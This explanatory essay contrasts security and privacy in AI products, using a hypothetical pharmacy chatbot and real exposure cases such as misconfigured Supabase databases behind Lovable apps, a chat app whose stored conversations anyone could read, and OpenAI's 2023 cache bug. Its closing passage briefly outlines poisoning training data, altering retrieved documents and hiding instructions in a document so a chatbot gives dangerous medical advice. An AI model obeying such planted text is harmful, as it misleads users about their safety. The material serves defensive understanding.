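# Privacy and Security in AI Systems: What Each Means, How They Interact, and Why Data Security Comes First

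## What security and privacy mean, and where an AI product keeps data

Information security is the protection of data and computer systems against unauthorized access, use, disclosure, alteration, disruption or destruction. Privacy is the appropriate handling of information about people, whether or not the system's owner has authorized that handling. The two overlap considerably, but a company can keep every intruder out of its records and still handle them in ways that the people in those records have good reason to object to.

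An AI product needs both security and privacy. The product is the whole service a user meets, usually an app, a database, one or more models, some connected tools, logs and a handful of outside suppliers. People type things into these services that they would otherwise tell a doctor or nobody, and more parties handle that text than most users suppose. Anyone arguing about whether data security comes before an AI company's other duties has to know which failures concern security and which concern privacy.

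A hypothetical example helps distinguish security from privacy. Suppose a pharmacy chain offers a chatbot for questions about medicines, and a customer types, "I take lithium. Can I take ibuprofen for my back pain?" She is right to ask, because ibuprofen can raise the lithium in her blood to a dangerous level. But her question also reveals a probable psychiatric diagnosis to anyone who reads it and knows that doctors prescribe lithium mainly for bipolar disorder.

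### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Specialists divide security into three properties. One is confidentiality, which means that only people with permission can read the data. The pharmacy's chatbot loses confidentiality if another customer opens the app and finds the lithium question in his history.

Integrity means that only people with permission can change the data or the system's behavior. Suppose someone without permission removes the ibuprofen warning from the medicine leaflets the chatbot uses to answer questions. The customer is then in more danger than if a stranger had read her message, even though her message is still private.

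Availability means that people can use the data and the service when they need them. It can fail even when no data is disclosed, for example when a flood of junk requests takes the chatbot down on the evening she asks, or when a botched update wipes her prescription record.

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder sorted security violations into unauthorized release of information (a failure of confidentiality), unauthorized modification (integrity) and unauthorized denial of use (availability). They wrote when many people shared one large computer, but their descriptions still apply. Their examples of denial of use include crashing the system and firing a bullet into the computer. Unauthorized release can include traffic analysis, in which an intruder sees only the pattern of use and infers some of the content from it. For example, someone who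 learns only that a certain phone contacts a fertility clinic's chatbot every night might infer that its owner is concerned about fertility.

Saltzer and Schroeder used "unauthorized" for anything that goes against the wishes of the person who controls the information, and they warned that the intruder may be an otherwise legitimate user of the system. In their airline example, a reservation agent may make and cancel bookings for passengers whose names he can supply, while a boarding agent may also print the full passenger list for her flights. The airline might withhold the list from the reservation agent so that a police request for it goes to the right level of management. A system that enforces such rules needs authentication, which checks who is making a request, and authorization, which checks whether that person is allowed to do what the request involves.

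Under the same definition, whether something is a violation depends on the wishes of whoever controls the information, who may not be the person it describes. If the pharmacy's management decides to sell its customers' questions, the sale is authorized and does not violate confidentiality, integrity or availability.

Saltzer and Schroeder defined privacy separately, as the ability of an individual or organization to decide whether, when and to whom to release information. They then set privacy aside and wrote about the mechanisms that help to achieve it. One passage, on "putting strings on information", comes close to the modern problem of keeping some control over data after its release. Their example was a taxpayer who shows his income to a tax adviser and does not want the adviser to pass it to a firm that prepares mailing lists. They judged that computer systems with such controls were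 rare and the mechanisms incomplete. Half a century later, a company that sends a customer's text to an outside model supplier still relies largely on a contract to keep that control.

### Overlapping circles

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes voluntary frameworks for managing security and privacy risks, which it draws as two overlapping circles. In NIST's *Relationship Between Cybersecurity and Privacy*, security risks come from unauthorized activity in a system, while privacy risks are risks to individuals from data processing itself, from collection to disposal. Controlling access to data helps with both because it limits who can see the data and what they can do with it. It is not enough for privacy, because some processing creates risks for people even without a security incident.

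The agency has maintained this position in two versions of its Privacy Framework. Lefkovitz and Boeckl (2020) wrote in *NIST Privacy Framework*, an overview of version 1.0, that privacy risks can arise by means unrelated to any loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability. Version 1.1, which is a draft, makes the same point in slightly different words. NIST (2025) opened the draft for comment in April 2025 and closed the comments in June. In a Data Privacy Week post, NIST (2026) promised the final text for later in 2026, but it does not appear to have published it yet.

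Some problems fall inside the privacy circle but outside the security one. The NIST draft (2025) gives the example of smart meters, which record a household's electricity use in fine detail. Certain communities worried about the installation of these meters because the readings could give insight into how people behave at home. People could feel watched even though the meters were working as intended and nobody had broken into anything. In a second example, smart-city technology might steer how people move through a town even when the data has no direct link to identifiable individuals. So a privacy problem need not involve personal data in the usual sense, which is information relating to an identified or identifiable person.

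NIST says security and privacy overlap in events such as theft by an outside attacker or an employee misusing records without authorization. The draft sorts privacy management into five functions, and only one of them, Protect-P, covers this overlap. The other four concern knowing what data the organization processes, governing it, giving people and organizations control over it, and communicating about it. This split shows how much of privacy management NIST thinks a security team would not cover, though it doesn't measure harm.

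AI systems can put privacy at risk with or without an attacker. NIST lists training on data that a company collected without people's consent, which requires no attacker. It also lists attacks such as membership inference, which works out from a model's behavior whether a given record was in its training data. An AI system can also reveal things about people by estimating attributes they never stated, a risk that NIST mentions and the lithium question illustrates.

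The two kinds of risk also call for different arithmetic. Security teams commonly work with threats, vulnerabilities, likelihood and impact. For privacy, NIST starts from a "problematic data action", meaning anything a system does with data that could cause a problem for individuals, and calculates

privacy risk = likelihood of the problematic data action × its impact.

The formula does not include an adversary. The problems it covers range from embarrassment and stigma to discrimination, lost money and physical harm. The second term, impact, is difficult to estimate because the company does the calculation but the customer suffers the harm. NIST acknowledges that organizations do not experience these problems directly and that people's experiences may be subjective. It suggests considering the costs to the company instead, such as fines, lost customers and a damaged reputation. This is practical,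 but a harm that customers never discover, or cannot trace to the pharmacy, will cost the pharmacy very little and may therefore get little weight in its calculation.

Alongside confidentiality, integrity and availability, NIST sets three objectives for privacy engineering, and their names are less friendly than their content.

Predictability means that individuals, owners and operators can make reliable assumptions about the data and what the system does with it. If the customer assumes that only a machine will read her question, but a contractor reads a sample of questions every week, the chatbot has low predictability, even if the contractor handles the questions responsibly.

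Manageability is the ability to collect, alter, delete or disclose one piece of data without doing the same to the rest. The pharmacy has it if staff can delete every copy of the lithium question without deleting her other messages.

Disassociability means processing data without tying it to a person or device any more than the operation requires. A model can explain how lithium and ibuprofen interact without the identity of the person asking, so a pharmacy can remove a customer's name and account number from her question before the text leaves its servers.

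NIST treats a low score on any of the three objectives as a sign that a system needs a closer privacy assessment, and it says an organization may have to trade one objective against another. The objectives are useful engineering targets, but they do not determine what a company ought to do with data. For example, a pharmacy could clearly disclose that it sells customers' questions to insurers and let each customer manage every detail of her record, and the sale might still be wrong.

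### Contextual integrity

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum gave the best-known account of what makes a use of information appropriate. In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), she argued that the gathering and spreading of information should fit its context and follow that context's norms of distribution. She built on the political philosopher Michael Walzer's idea of "spheres of justice", which holds that different parts of social life have their own rules about who should get what. She was criticizing public surveillance, which she thought could violate a right to privacy even though the people being watched were in plain view.

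*Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)* (Zimmer, 2005) gives the standard medical example, in which it is appropriate for a patient to share details of his physical condition but not his salary. This is a norm of appropriateness, which determines what information belongs in a setting. Norms of distribution cover where that information may go next.

The developed theory describes every flow of information by five parameters. Nissenbaum's *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* lists them as sender, recipient, subject, information type and transmission principle. The subject is the person the information is about. The transmission principle is the terms on which the information moves, such as by consent, by coercion, by sale, by theft, in confidence, with a warrant or surreptitiously. Nissenbaum (2013) gives these examples and calls the range of such principles indefinitely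 large.

In the lithium question, the customer is both the sender and the subject, and the pharmacy is the recipient. The information type is a current medicine, from which a reader can infer a diagnosis. The transmission principle is that she shares this in confidence to get a safe answer. People have long asked pharmacists such questions, so the flow fits the norms of the setting.

Changing one parameter while holding the others fixed can change whether the flow is appropriate. If the recipient becomes the customer's employer, the flow breaks the norm even though the message is the same. If the chatbot requires her salary before it will answer, the information type is wrong for the setting. A sister who asks on the customer's behalf follows the norm, since families do this at pharmacies every day, but a former husband who sends the same sentence about her in the hope of getting material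 for a custody case breaks it. If she has already swallowed the tablets and collapsed, a pharmacist who tells the ambulance crew about the lithium without her consent acts appropriately.

The ambulance case shows how contextual integrity differs from the older definition of privacy as a person's power to decide about release. On the older view, disclosure without the patient's consent is a loss of privacy, though perhaps a justified one. Nissenbaum's theory does not count it as a violation, because the norms of medicine provide for it. The two views also differ on the customer who taps "I agree" on forty pages of terms. She has, at least formally, made a decision about release. Yet *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, a later critique of the theory, quotes Nissenbaum's remark that people do not read privacy policies, do not understand them when they do, and could not realistically read them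 all even if they wanted to. Her answer, in *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online* (2011), is that substantive norms specific to each context should limit what websites collect and with whom they share it.

Contextual integrity seems to give the better answer in both cases. The point about consent matters especially for AI products, because the terms of service are often all the customer gets to decide on. The theory also has few open opponents. *The Danger of Contextual Integrity* reports that a review of scientists who discuss the theory found no dissenters, but this is perhaps a weaker endorsement than it appears, because the scientists understood the theory to varying degrees.

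The theory is harder to apply, however, when the setting is new. The pharmacy's chatbot inherits the norms of the pharmacy counter, but a general-purpose chatbot may receive the same eleven words from one person who treats it as a doctor, another as a friend and a third as a search engine, and those relationships have very different norms. Nissenbaum holds that people can use the theory both to identify what a new practice has disrupted and to find grounds for accepting or rejecting it. Filling in the five parameters is enough to identify the disruption, but reasonable people may still disagree about the grounds.

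### One message and its readers

A company can't apply any of this without knowing where its data goes. NIST recommends a data map, which shows the components that process data, who owns or operates each one, and what it does with which data. Few customers see such a map. Designs vary, but a typical map for the pharmacy's chatbot would look something like this.

The customer types her question into the app on her phone, and the app usually keeps a copy of the conversation there. Anyone holding the unlocked phone can read it. Code from outside companies that the developers have built into the app to measure use or report crashes can also read it, if the developers have given that code access to the text. The app then sends the message over an encrypted connection, so the operator of the local wireless network cannot read it but may still see that her phone contacted the pharmacy's service.

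That encryption ends at the pharmacy's server, which has to read the message to process it. The server authenticates the customer and writes the message into a database, next to her account number and the time. She can read it there, and so can the pharmacy's database administrators and any engineers and support staff with the right permissions. The cloud company that hosts the database may also be technically able to read it, depending on who holds the encryption keys. An access rule should prevent other customers from reading it. Some databases enforce such a rule record by record, which is called row-level security. Encrypting the stored data adds protection against someone who steals the disk, but not against someone who signs in with a valid key, because the database decrypts the records for them.

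Next, the server gathers material to help the model answer. In a common design, software converts the question into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and looks for stored passages with similar embeddings. The model that computes the embedding may belong to another company, in which case the question leaves the pharmacy before the main model starts to answer it. The search might return a leaflet on lithium. It might also return the customer's own prescription record, and the bundle would then include her dose and her psychiatrist's name as well as what she typed.

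The server combines the pharmacy's standing instructions, the retrieved passages and the conversation so far into a single text, the prompt, and sends it to the model provider. In ordinary operation, the provider's machines need the text in readable form to compute a reply, so the provider has access to it, as do any of its staff with the necessary permissions. In many chatbots, the model keeps nothing between requests, so the app resends the whole conversation at each turn. If the customer asks five follow-up questions, her sentence about lithium goes to the provider six times.

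The pharmacy's engineers log requests to trace faults, and a log entry that contains the whole request includes the question. Another supplier often stores the log under separate access rules and a separate deletion schedule, so the database's rules don't apply to it. The provider may also keep a log to detect abuse of its models, for a period that depends on the contract.

A company's staff or contractors may also read a sample of conversations to judge the quality of the answers, or read particular ones after a complaint or an automatic warning. Reviewers may see the text without a name attached, but a customer who has mentioned her street, employer and psychiatrist may still be identifiable.

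Finally, if the terms allow it, the pharmacy or the provider may add the conversation to the training data for a later model. The people who prepare that data can read the conversation, and a model sometimes memorizes a passage and later reproduces it for a stranger.

If the customer later presses "delete", the app removes the message from her screen and should also remove it from the database. Copies remain in the database backup, the pharmacy's log, the provider's log, the reviewers' queue and the training set unless somebody has built deletion into each of them. A system that leaves these copies behind lacks manageability.

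No step on this path involves a break-in. Everyone who reads the question along the way, except whoever picks up the phone, has permission from one of the companies involved, and a security audit could approve all of that authorized access. Contextual integrity, however, requires a new judgment each time the question passes to another recipient. A model provider that processes the question to answer it, under a duty of confidence, looks much like a laboratory that tests a patient's blood for her doctor. Human review to catch dangerous medical errors is also defensible, more so if the pharmacy has told its customers about it. Training a general-purpose model on messages that identify the customer is much harder to reconcile with her purpose in asking about her back.

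### Secure or not, appropriate or not

A pharmacy can therefore have either security or appropriate use without the other. In the table, "secure" means only people the pharmacy has authorized can read or change the data, and "appropriate" describes what the pharmacy deliberately does with it. All four cases are invented.

Appropriate use on an insecure system is the least clear-cut of these cases. The customer gave the pharmacy her information in confidence, which includes an obligation to take some care of it. A pharmacy that leaves its database open is therefore already partly failing her, even if it intends to use the data appropriately. This case falls in the overlap in the NIST diagram. Inappropriate use on a secure system falls outside the overlap, and better security would not fix it.

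| | Appropriate use | Inappropriate use |
|---|---|---|
| **Secure** | The pharmacy uses the lithium question only to answer it. Its contract bars the model provider from any other use, and well-tested access rules keep everyone else out. | Behind the same access rules, and with management's approval, the marketing department picks out customers with a likely psychiatric diagnosis and sells the list to a life insurer. |
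| **Insecure** | The pharmacy uses the question only to answer it, but a developer forgot to switch on row-level security. Any customer who alters the account number in a request can read a stranger's conversations. Nobody has tried it yet. | The pharmacy compiles the list for the insurer and leaves the file at a public web address, where a stranger finds it and downloads it. |

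## How AI products expose data through ordinary engineering faults

Researchers have found thousands of real apps with the same fault as the pharmacy's app, whose developer forgot to switch on row-level security. The AI model is rarely to blame. Usually, someone building an ordinary web service around the model, or with its help, left out a security check, which let strangers read people's messages, email addresses or passport numbers.

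News reports use "leak" for both exposures and breaches. An exposure means that outsiders could reach the data, whether or not anyone took it. A breach means that somebody accessed, disclosed, altered or lost data without authorization. Researchers blur this distinction a little because they usually prove an exposure by opening some strangers' records, though that is far from theft. A company often can't tell whether thieves found the data before the researcher did. If anyone can query its database, a thief's requests look much like everyone else's, and the logs may not go back far enough.

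### Databases with missing rules

In the pharmacy's design, a server stands between the customer's phone and the database and can refuse bad requests. Many apps built with AI tools have no such server. Lovable, a Stockholm company, lets people describe an app in plain English and has an AI write it, a practice called vibe coding. Apps made with Lovable often store their data with Supabase, which hosts databases and lets browsers query them directly.

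When someone visits such an app, the browser downloads a page containing the database's address and a public key. The key identifies the project to Supabase but doesn't identify the visitor, because every visitor gets the same one. If the visitor signs in, her browser also receives a token that identifies her, which it sends with later requests. The browser then requests, say, the messages of customer 412, and the database sends them.

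Nothing in the browser can enforce that number. A visitor can open the developer tools that come with every major browser, copy the request and change 412 to 413, or delete the condition and ask for the whole table. The visitor can send these requests even if the app has no button for them, and only the rules stored in the database restrict what they return.

For the pharmacy's messages, the rule could take two lines:

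```
alter table messages enable row level security;
create policy "own messages" on messages for select using (auth.uid() = customer_id);
```

The first line makes the database withhold every row unless a rule allows access. The second allows access to a row only when the identity in the visitor's token matches the customer recorded in that row. With both in place, a request for the whole table returns only the visitor's own messages, and the public key is harmless. This protection depends on correct rules, according to Supabase's *Aikido*, a page about a scanner that looks for missing or faulty rules.

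A developer can forget to switch on row-level security, write a rule whose condition is always true, or let any signed-in user read every row in an app where anyone may sign up. He can also write a good rule for signed-in users but forget about visitors who never sign in. In all these cases the app looks the same to him, because its pages still request only the right rows. If he switches on row-level security without writing a rule, he gets an empty screen, which he will notice at once and may fix by allowing too much. Ganglani (2026), in *Lovable AI Data Leak*, calls the design a trap for people who don't know about it, since the protection is off until somebody turns it on.

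The fault became widely known through Matt Palmer, who worked at Replit, a competitor of Lovable. *Statement on CVE-2025-48757* (Palmer, 2025) describes how he inspected the network requests of Linkable, a Lovable-built site that turned LinkedIn profiles into websites. He changed one query and obtained the site's whole table of users, with the email addresses of about 500 people. He and a colleague, Kody Low, then wrote a script that visited the home pages of 1,645 apps in Lovable's public showcase. The script recorded each page's requests to outside services and tried to change them to return all the data. It succeeded at 303 web addresses across 170 apps. Some returned names, phone numbers and payment details. Others returned the developers' own keys for services such as Google Maps, which an outsider could use at the developers' expense.

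Two months later he went back to Linkable. Row-level security now appeared to work for requests from signed-in users. But when he removed the token, the database treated him as an anonymous visitor, and he could still read the records and add one of his own. Lovable had meanwhile added a security scan, but by Palmer's account it checked only whether a table had any rule, and Linkable's table apparently did.

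Lovable disputes that this was a flaw in its product. *CVE-2025-48757 Detail* (2025), the entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, records the company's position that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their app's data.

There is some evidence that other people used the gap. On April 14, 2025, an engineer at the software company Palantir announced that he had found it independently. He had extracted debt amounts, home addresses and keys. Palmer counts this as active exploitation. It does prove that another outsider read private data, though most people wouldn't call an engineer who announces his find under his own name a data thief.

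### How many apps are open

In November 2026 the Hamburg security firm Crissy Field published a much larger survey, conducted with the newspaper *Handelsblatt*. Its sample, taken from the public web archive Common Crawl, contained 159,041 Lovable projects from December 2025 to September 2026. Of these, 34,545 used Supabase. KIberblick's *Lovable-Apps* (2026) reports that 24,664 sites sent database records to the browser on the first visit, before any login.

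An online shop has to show its products to people who haven't signed in, so sending records to strangers is not in itself a fault. The researchers therefore looked at what the records contained, and made further read-only requests with the same public key. They found email addresses on 7,403 of the sites, in 10,560 tables. Individual finds included more than 200,000 chat messages, over 80,000 profiles from a forum, more than 1,000 records with passport numbers and 280,000 emails that one company had sent to its customers. They also found contracts, invoices and photographs.

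A classifier then marked about 4,000 apps as exposing privacy-sensitive data, using a confidence threshold of 85 percent. Ganglani's figure of 15.9 percent almost certainly refers to the 24,664 sites that sent records on the first visit, which gives about 3,900 apps. It cannot refer to all 34,545 Lovable apps that used Supabase, as Ganglani says, because that would give about 5,500. The flagged apps are about 11 percent of all the Supabase projects in the sample and about 2.5 percent of all the Lovable projects.

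Even with the right denominator, the figure is an estimate that could be too high or too low. The classifier makes mistakes, and the firm acknowledged that some of the email addresses were public contact details or test data. The figure may also miss some exposed data, because the researchers did not download whole databases, left out Lovable's own built-in database, and could not detect on a first visit every open table in apps that show nothing before login. Common Crawl is not a representative sample of Lovable apps, and Crissy Field sells security reviews, so it has a commercial interest in finding problems. These limits cast little doubt on the finding that passport numbers and private chats were readable.

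*Handelsblatt* reported that data thieves could have been using the gap for at least a year, but KIberblick reports no confirmed case of a criminal doing so.

Palmer's 10.3 percent (170 of 1,645 apps) and Crissy Field's 15.9 percent, measured eighteen months apart, do not show that the problem grew by half, because the surveys used different denominators. Palmer divided by every app in the showcase, including any that had no database, while Crissy Field divided by sites that were already sending out records. If Crissy Field had divided by all its Lovable projects, its figure would have been three quarters lower than Palmer's. The surveys also counted different things. Palmer looked only at home pages and counted an app if he could widen one of its requests, regardless of what came back, while Crissy Field used a classifier to look for sensitive content. Palmer's apps also came from a showcase,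 where one would expect more polished work.

In September 2026, the security company UpGuard published a study that was not limited to Lovable. Loupia (2026), in *Plus de 16 000 bases de données Supabase exposent des données personnelles*, reports that UpGuard could read 16,326 Supabase databases without credentials and that more than half contained personal data. According to *Security monitoring for AI-built apps*, a page by the vendor Abbi Labs, UpGuard checked about 300,000 websites that use Supabase and used each site's own public key to request a table named "users". It found personal data in 9,104 databases, equal to about 3 percent of the websites. Christopher Helm had checked 670 German websites in May 2026 and found nearly half of the Supabase databases open, according to KIberblick.

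The most alarming percentage comes from Symbiotic Security's *We Scanned 1,072 Vibe Coded Apps, 98% Had Security Flaws* (2026). The company, which sells security tools, counted findings of every severity, and slightly over half of its 6,185 findings were low severity or informational. Sixteen percent of the apps had a critical flaw.

| Survey | What the researchers divided by | What they counted | Share |
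|---|---|---|---|
| Crissy Field, 2026 (in Ganglani) | 24,664 Lovable sites that sent records on the first visit | Sites a classifier marked as exposing sensitive data | 15.9% |
| Palmer, 2025 | 1,645 apps in Lovable's showcase | Apps with a home-page request he could widen | 10.3% |
| UpGuard, 2026 (in Abbi Labs) | About 300,000 websites using Supabase | Readable databases with personal data | About 3% |
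| Symbiotic Security, 2026 | 1,072 AI-built apps using Supabase | Apps with a critical flaw | 16% |

Each of these percentages depends on a particular definition of an insecure AI app, so the absolute numbers are more useful. Teams using different methods each found private data on many live sites without breaking any protection. Ganglani remarks that the attack needed only the tab in a browser's developer tools that lists network requests.

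An open table is easy to fix once someone knows about it. KIberblick advises app owners to switch on row-level security for every table, limit users to their own entries, and then test with an account that should have no rights. Linkable suggests also testing without an account. Lovable automatically runs a quick scan when somebody publishes an app, but the owner has to start the more thorough one. The company says its scans do not guarantee complete security.

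Reaching all the owners is much harder. In an older case involving Google's Firebase, which also lets apps connect directly to a hosted database, a research team found more than 124 million unprotected records across 900 sites. Willison (2024), in *900 Sites, 125 million accounts, 1 vulnerability*, found it most worrying that only 24 percent of the owners the team contacted shipped a fix. A safe default works even if nobody reads a warning email. Supabase moved toward one on October 30, 2026, when it stopped making new tables reachable over the web by default, as Abbi Labs notes. Existing tables kept their access, so the change does not protect the apps that researchers had already found open.

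### Weak logins and open storage

Some apps don't even require a login. In May 2026 the Israeli firm Red Access reported 380,000 publicly accessible apps and other assets built with tools from Lovable, Base44, Replit and Netlify. About 5,000 of them contained sensitive corporate data. Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) reports that some of the tools made apps public by default, and that search engines had indexed many of them. An employee who builds a sales dashboard for six colleagues may therefore publish it to everyone. Cyberdine Systems' *Grok Build* describes the same problem in another AI app builder, where anyone could open more than 35,000 apps without signing in. Many of those apps held customer data.

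Some owners want their pages to be public, so not all of the 380,000 public assets are failures. The roughly 5,000 assets with sensitive data, 1.3 percent of the total, give a better estimate of the number of failures.

An app can also authenticate its users without properly checking what data each one is authorized to see. Chat & Ask AI, an app with a claimed user base of more than 50 million, passes users' questions to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It kept its data in Firebase, which by default makes it easy for anyone to become an "authenticated" user. In this app, that status was enough to reach the storage that held everyone's conversations, because the app never checked whether a conversation belonged to the person requesting it.

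An independent researcher who goes by Harry found the fault, and the case became public in early 2026. According to 404 Media's *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users Private Conversations*, he said he had access to 300 million messages from more than 25 million users. He extracted about a million messages from 60,000 users for analysis. The files held each user's complete, timestamped chat history, the name the user had given the chatbot, and the model it used. Users had asked about painless ways to kill themselves, how to write a suicide note and how to make methamphetamine.

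Even flawless security at the large model companies would not have prevented this exposure. Their role ended when they returned an answer, and strangers could read the copy that the app itself kept. App store review offers little reassurance either. heise online's *Millionfold data leaks at AI apps* notes that Apple's reviewers apparently look mainly for malware and compliance with Apple's development rules, and do not inspect the servers and databases behind an app.

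The toy maker Bondu made an even simpler mistake with the web portal for its AI-powered stuffed toys, which talk with children. The portal let parents review the conversations and staff monitor the product. In January 2026, *WIRED* reported that the security researchers Joseph Thacker and Joel Margolis had signed in with an ordinary Google account and could then read more than 50,000 chat transcripts, along with children's names and birth dates. Google had confirmed who they were, but the portal didn't check whether they were the child's parents or worked for Bondu. Bondu took the portal down within minutes of hearing from them, restored it the next day with a proper check, and said it had found no sign of access by anyone else.

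Another company, Miko, makes a talking robot for children. In early 2026, the offices of two US senators reported that Miko had left recordings of the robot's replies in publicly accessible storage. The recordings included only the robot's side of the conversation, but a reply can repeat a child's name or reveal what the child asked.

In October 2026, 302.ai, a service that sells access to many companies' models through one account, exposed 17.6 million files. This total is hard to compare with Bondu's 50,000 transcripts because one file may hold a logo and another a scanned contract. Readers would learn much more from a count of the people affected and a description of what strangers could find out about each, but companies and researchers often have only the file count.

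### One customer's data in another customer's session

A service may block all outsiders and still show one customer's data to another. Engineers call the separation between customers tenant isolation. AI services depend heavily on it because thousands of people share the same machines at once.

The best-documented failure happened at OpenAI on March 20, 2023. Some ChatGPT users opened the sidebar that lists past conversations and saw titles from other people's conversations. OpenAI took the service offline and, in a post-mortem published four days later, traced the fault to redis-py, an open-source library.

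OpenAI kept frequently used information about its users in a cache, a fast temporary store that reduces the number of requests to the main database. Its servers shared a pool of connections to the cache. Normally, a server took a connection from the pool, sent a request for one user, received the reply and returned the connection. Requests and replies waited in separate queues, and the software matched them by their order.

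The fault occurred when a server cancelled a request after sending it but before receiving the reply. The connection went back to the pool with the first user's reply still waiting in it. The next request on that connection could come from a different user, and the server would treat the leftover reply as the answer to that request. In most cases the data was of the wrong type, so the user got an error message. When the type matched, the page showed another user's information with no error message.

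The bug did little harm until 1 a.m. Pacific time that Monday, when a change OpenAI made to its servers caused a spike in cancelled requests. Over the next nine hours, other people may have been able to see the names, email and payment addresses, card expiry dates and last four digits of the card numbers of 1.2 percent of the active ChatGPT Plus subscribers. Some subscription emails also went to the wrong people. The first message of a new conversation could appear in someone else's history if both people were active at around the same time.

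OpenAI believed that strangers saw the payment data of extremely few people, because a subscriber had to open a particular page or one of the misdirected emails during those hours. The 1.2 percent is therefore an upper estimate of exposure. No intruder caused the breach, and no one has shown that data was stolen, but disclosure certainly occurred, since users saw titles that weren't theirs.

OpenAI and the maintainers of redis-py fixed the bug, and OpenAI added a check that data from the cache matches the user who requested it. The check is the more valuable measure for other companies because it would stop a mismatched reply from reaching the user, whatever caused the mismatch.

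Asana, which makes project management software, had a similar failure in a newer kind of component. On May 1, 2025, it launched a connector that let AI models read and update customers' projects through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking models to other services. On June 4, it discovered that the connector could show one organization's information to users in another. Asana took the connector offline and restored it on June 17. The problem affected about 1,000 customers, and the company attributed it to its own bug rather than a hack. Asana published much less than OpenAI had about how the failure happened.

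A connector like Asana's adds another place where a service has to enforce its permissions. Asana had built up checks on its ordinary website over years, but a new route to the same projects needs those checks too. A person who asks an AI for "all overdue tasks" may not immediately notice that two of them come from another firm. Information can also spread further than it would on a web page, because the model may summarize it in a document or send it to another tool.

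Lovable's own platform had an authorization failure in April 2026, separate from the faults in the apps people had built with it. The OECD's *Lovable AI App Builder Exposes Sensitive User Data via API Flaw* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, describes unauthorized access to chat histories, source code and customer records from thousands of projects. Lovable denied there had been a data breach. The chat histories were conversations in which people had told the AI what to build, and these can reveal a lot about a business. Somebody who asks for help with a refund system may paste in a complaint, a customer's address and a password for the payment service.

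Supabase offers its customers an AI assistant for writing database queries, and an organization can decide how much of its data the assistant may send to OpenAI. Anthropic's vulnerability report *ANT-2026-Y9HESEM8* describes a flaw in how the server enforced that choice. A request named an organization and a project. The server looked up the organization's consent and then let the AI query the project, without checking that the project belonged to the organization. A request could therefore use the consent of an organization that had agreed to share everything to query a project belonging to one that had refused.

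Records could then go to OpenAI from a project whose owner had opted out, or from one subject to HIPAA, the US law on health information. Supabase had a control that forced sharing off for organizations with sensitive health projects, but it ran only in the browser, where the user can bypass it. Anthropic found the flaw by analyzing the code and had not reproduced it on a running system, so this is a demonstrated programming error with no known disclosure. The privacy promise depended on a security check, which failed because the software looked at someone else's recorded choice instead of the organization's refusal.

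### Suppliers

Every supplier on the pharmacy's data map can expose the lithium question. A supplier needs access to do its work, and a thief with the supplier's credentials gets the same access, so the pharmacy's own rules will not stop him.

In November 2025, OpenAI lost data through Mixpanel, a company whose software it used to track activity on its developer website. An attacker got into part of Mixpanel's systems and exported a dataset about people with accounts for OpenAI's programming interface (API), including their names, email addresses, approximate locations, browser details and account identifiers. OpenAI said the dataset did not contain chats, passwords, payment details or API keys. It stopped using Mixpanel and warned the affected people about phishing, since a fraudster who knows that someone is an OpenAI developer can write a more convincing fake email.

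In this case somebody did take the data, but it was far less sensitive than the chats Harry could have copied from Chat & Ask AI. An exposure can be worse than a confirmed theft. A person whose suicidal messages were readable for months has more to fear, even if nobody read them, than a developer whose browser version was stolen.

The Mixpanel case also shows the value of data minimization, which means collecting and keeping only the personal data needed for a stated purpose. Measuring how developers move through a website rarely requires their names and email addresses. A random number for each visitor would usually be enough, and if Mixpanel had received only those numbers, the attacker could not have exported names or email addresses from it.

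data://disrupted's *Gefahr durch Drittanbieter* describes a theft reported in November 2026. Intruders used compromised credentials of Fireworks AI, a company that runs AI models for other businesses, to read Uber's systems. They took records on 149,346 drivers, including full names, home addresses, dates of birth, driving license numbers and high-resolution pictures of the licenses. A clear picture of a license with the matching address is especially useful for identity theft.

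data://disrupted attributes part of the danger to speed. Companies are connecting AI suppliers to their systems very quickly and often give them broad access to internal databases, because the models need real data to produce useful results. Real data doesn't have to mean all of it. If a model has to read one driver's license, the supplier needs that picture for a few seconds, and a credential that works only for that picture and then expires is worth very little to a thief. Building such narrow access takes more work than handing over a general key. The temptation to skip the work is strong when a competitor has launched the same feature already.

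Customers usually have no say in which suppliers a company uses. A driver may consider whether to trust Uber before choosing it, but he doesn't choose its suppliers and may first learn of them from a letter about a data theft.

### Old faults with more revealing contents

Almost every fault described here is older than the current AI industry. In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, Check Point Research's *Mobile app developers misconfiguration of third party services leave personal data* described a taxi app called T'Leva. A single request to its open database returned passengers' names, phone numbers, journeys and chats with drivers. The 900 Firebase sites that Willison wrote about exposed 106 million email addresses and 20 million passwords. Caches were also mixing up customers' sessions, and thieves were using suppliers' credentials, long before companies added language models to their products.

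It is hard to establish whether AI makes these faults more common. Loupia reports that UpGuard blames apps designed by AI coding agents. This is plausible, because people who could not have published a database-backed app in 2020 can now do it in an afternoon, and they are poorly placed to review rules they didn't write and may not know exist. But Palmer and Crissy Field looked only at Lovable apps. To show that AI-written apps are worse, a researcher would have to run the same test on comparable apps by human programmers, whose own record with Firebase was poor. The number of new apps is enough to produce many more exposures even if the rate per app has stayed the same.

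AI does create new places for ordinary engineering faults. Asana's connector and the consent setting in Supabase's assistant both had to enforce permissions that would not have existed without an AI model. The checks are familiar, since each determines whether the requester may have a particular record, but engineers have to remember to include them in new components that companies often rush to launch.

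The databases differ most clearly in what they contain. The taxi app's chats were about where to meet. People ask a chatbot about a lump, a debt, an affair or a wish to die, partly because they believe that no human is listening. Unlike a password, a psychiatric history can't be changed after it leaks, and the person it describes can't make a stranger forget it. Chat apps also tend to keep all of a user's conversations under one account, because users like to find their old chats again. Harry's sample contained an average of about 17 messages for each of its 60,000 users, and each user's file held every conversation the app had kept.

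## How data and instructions are corrupted, and how services fail

An outsider who can read a database can often write to it too, as Palmer could on Linkable.

In an AI product, unauthorized changes can also happen outside the database. An attacker who wants the pharmacy's chatbot to tell the customer that ibuprofen is safe with lithium could delete lithium from her prescription record. He could also publish false pages about the two drugs and hope that a model developer trains on them, alter the leaflet that the chatbot looks up, or hide a sentence in a document so that the model treats it as an instruction from the pharmacy. The customer would get the same confident reply each time, but these changes differ greatly in how many people they affect and how hard they are to undo.

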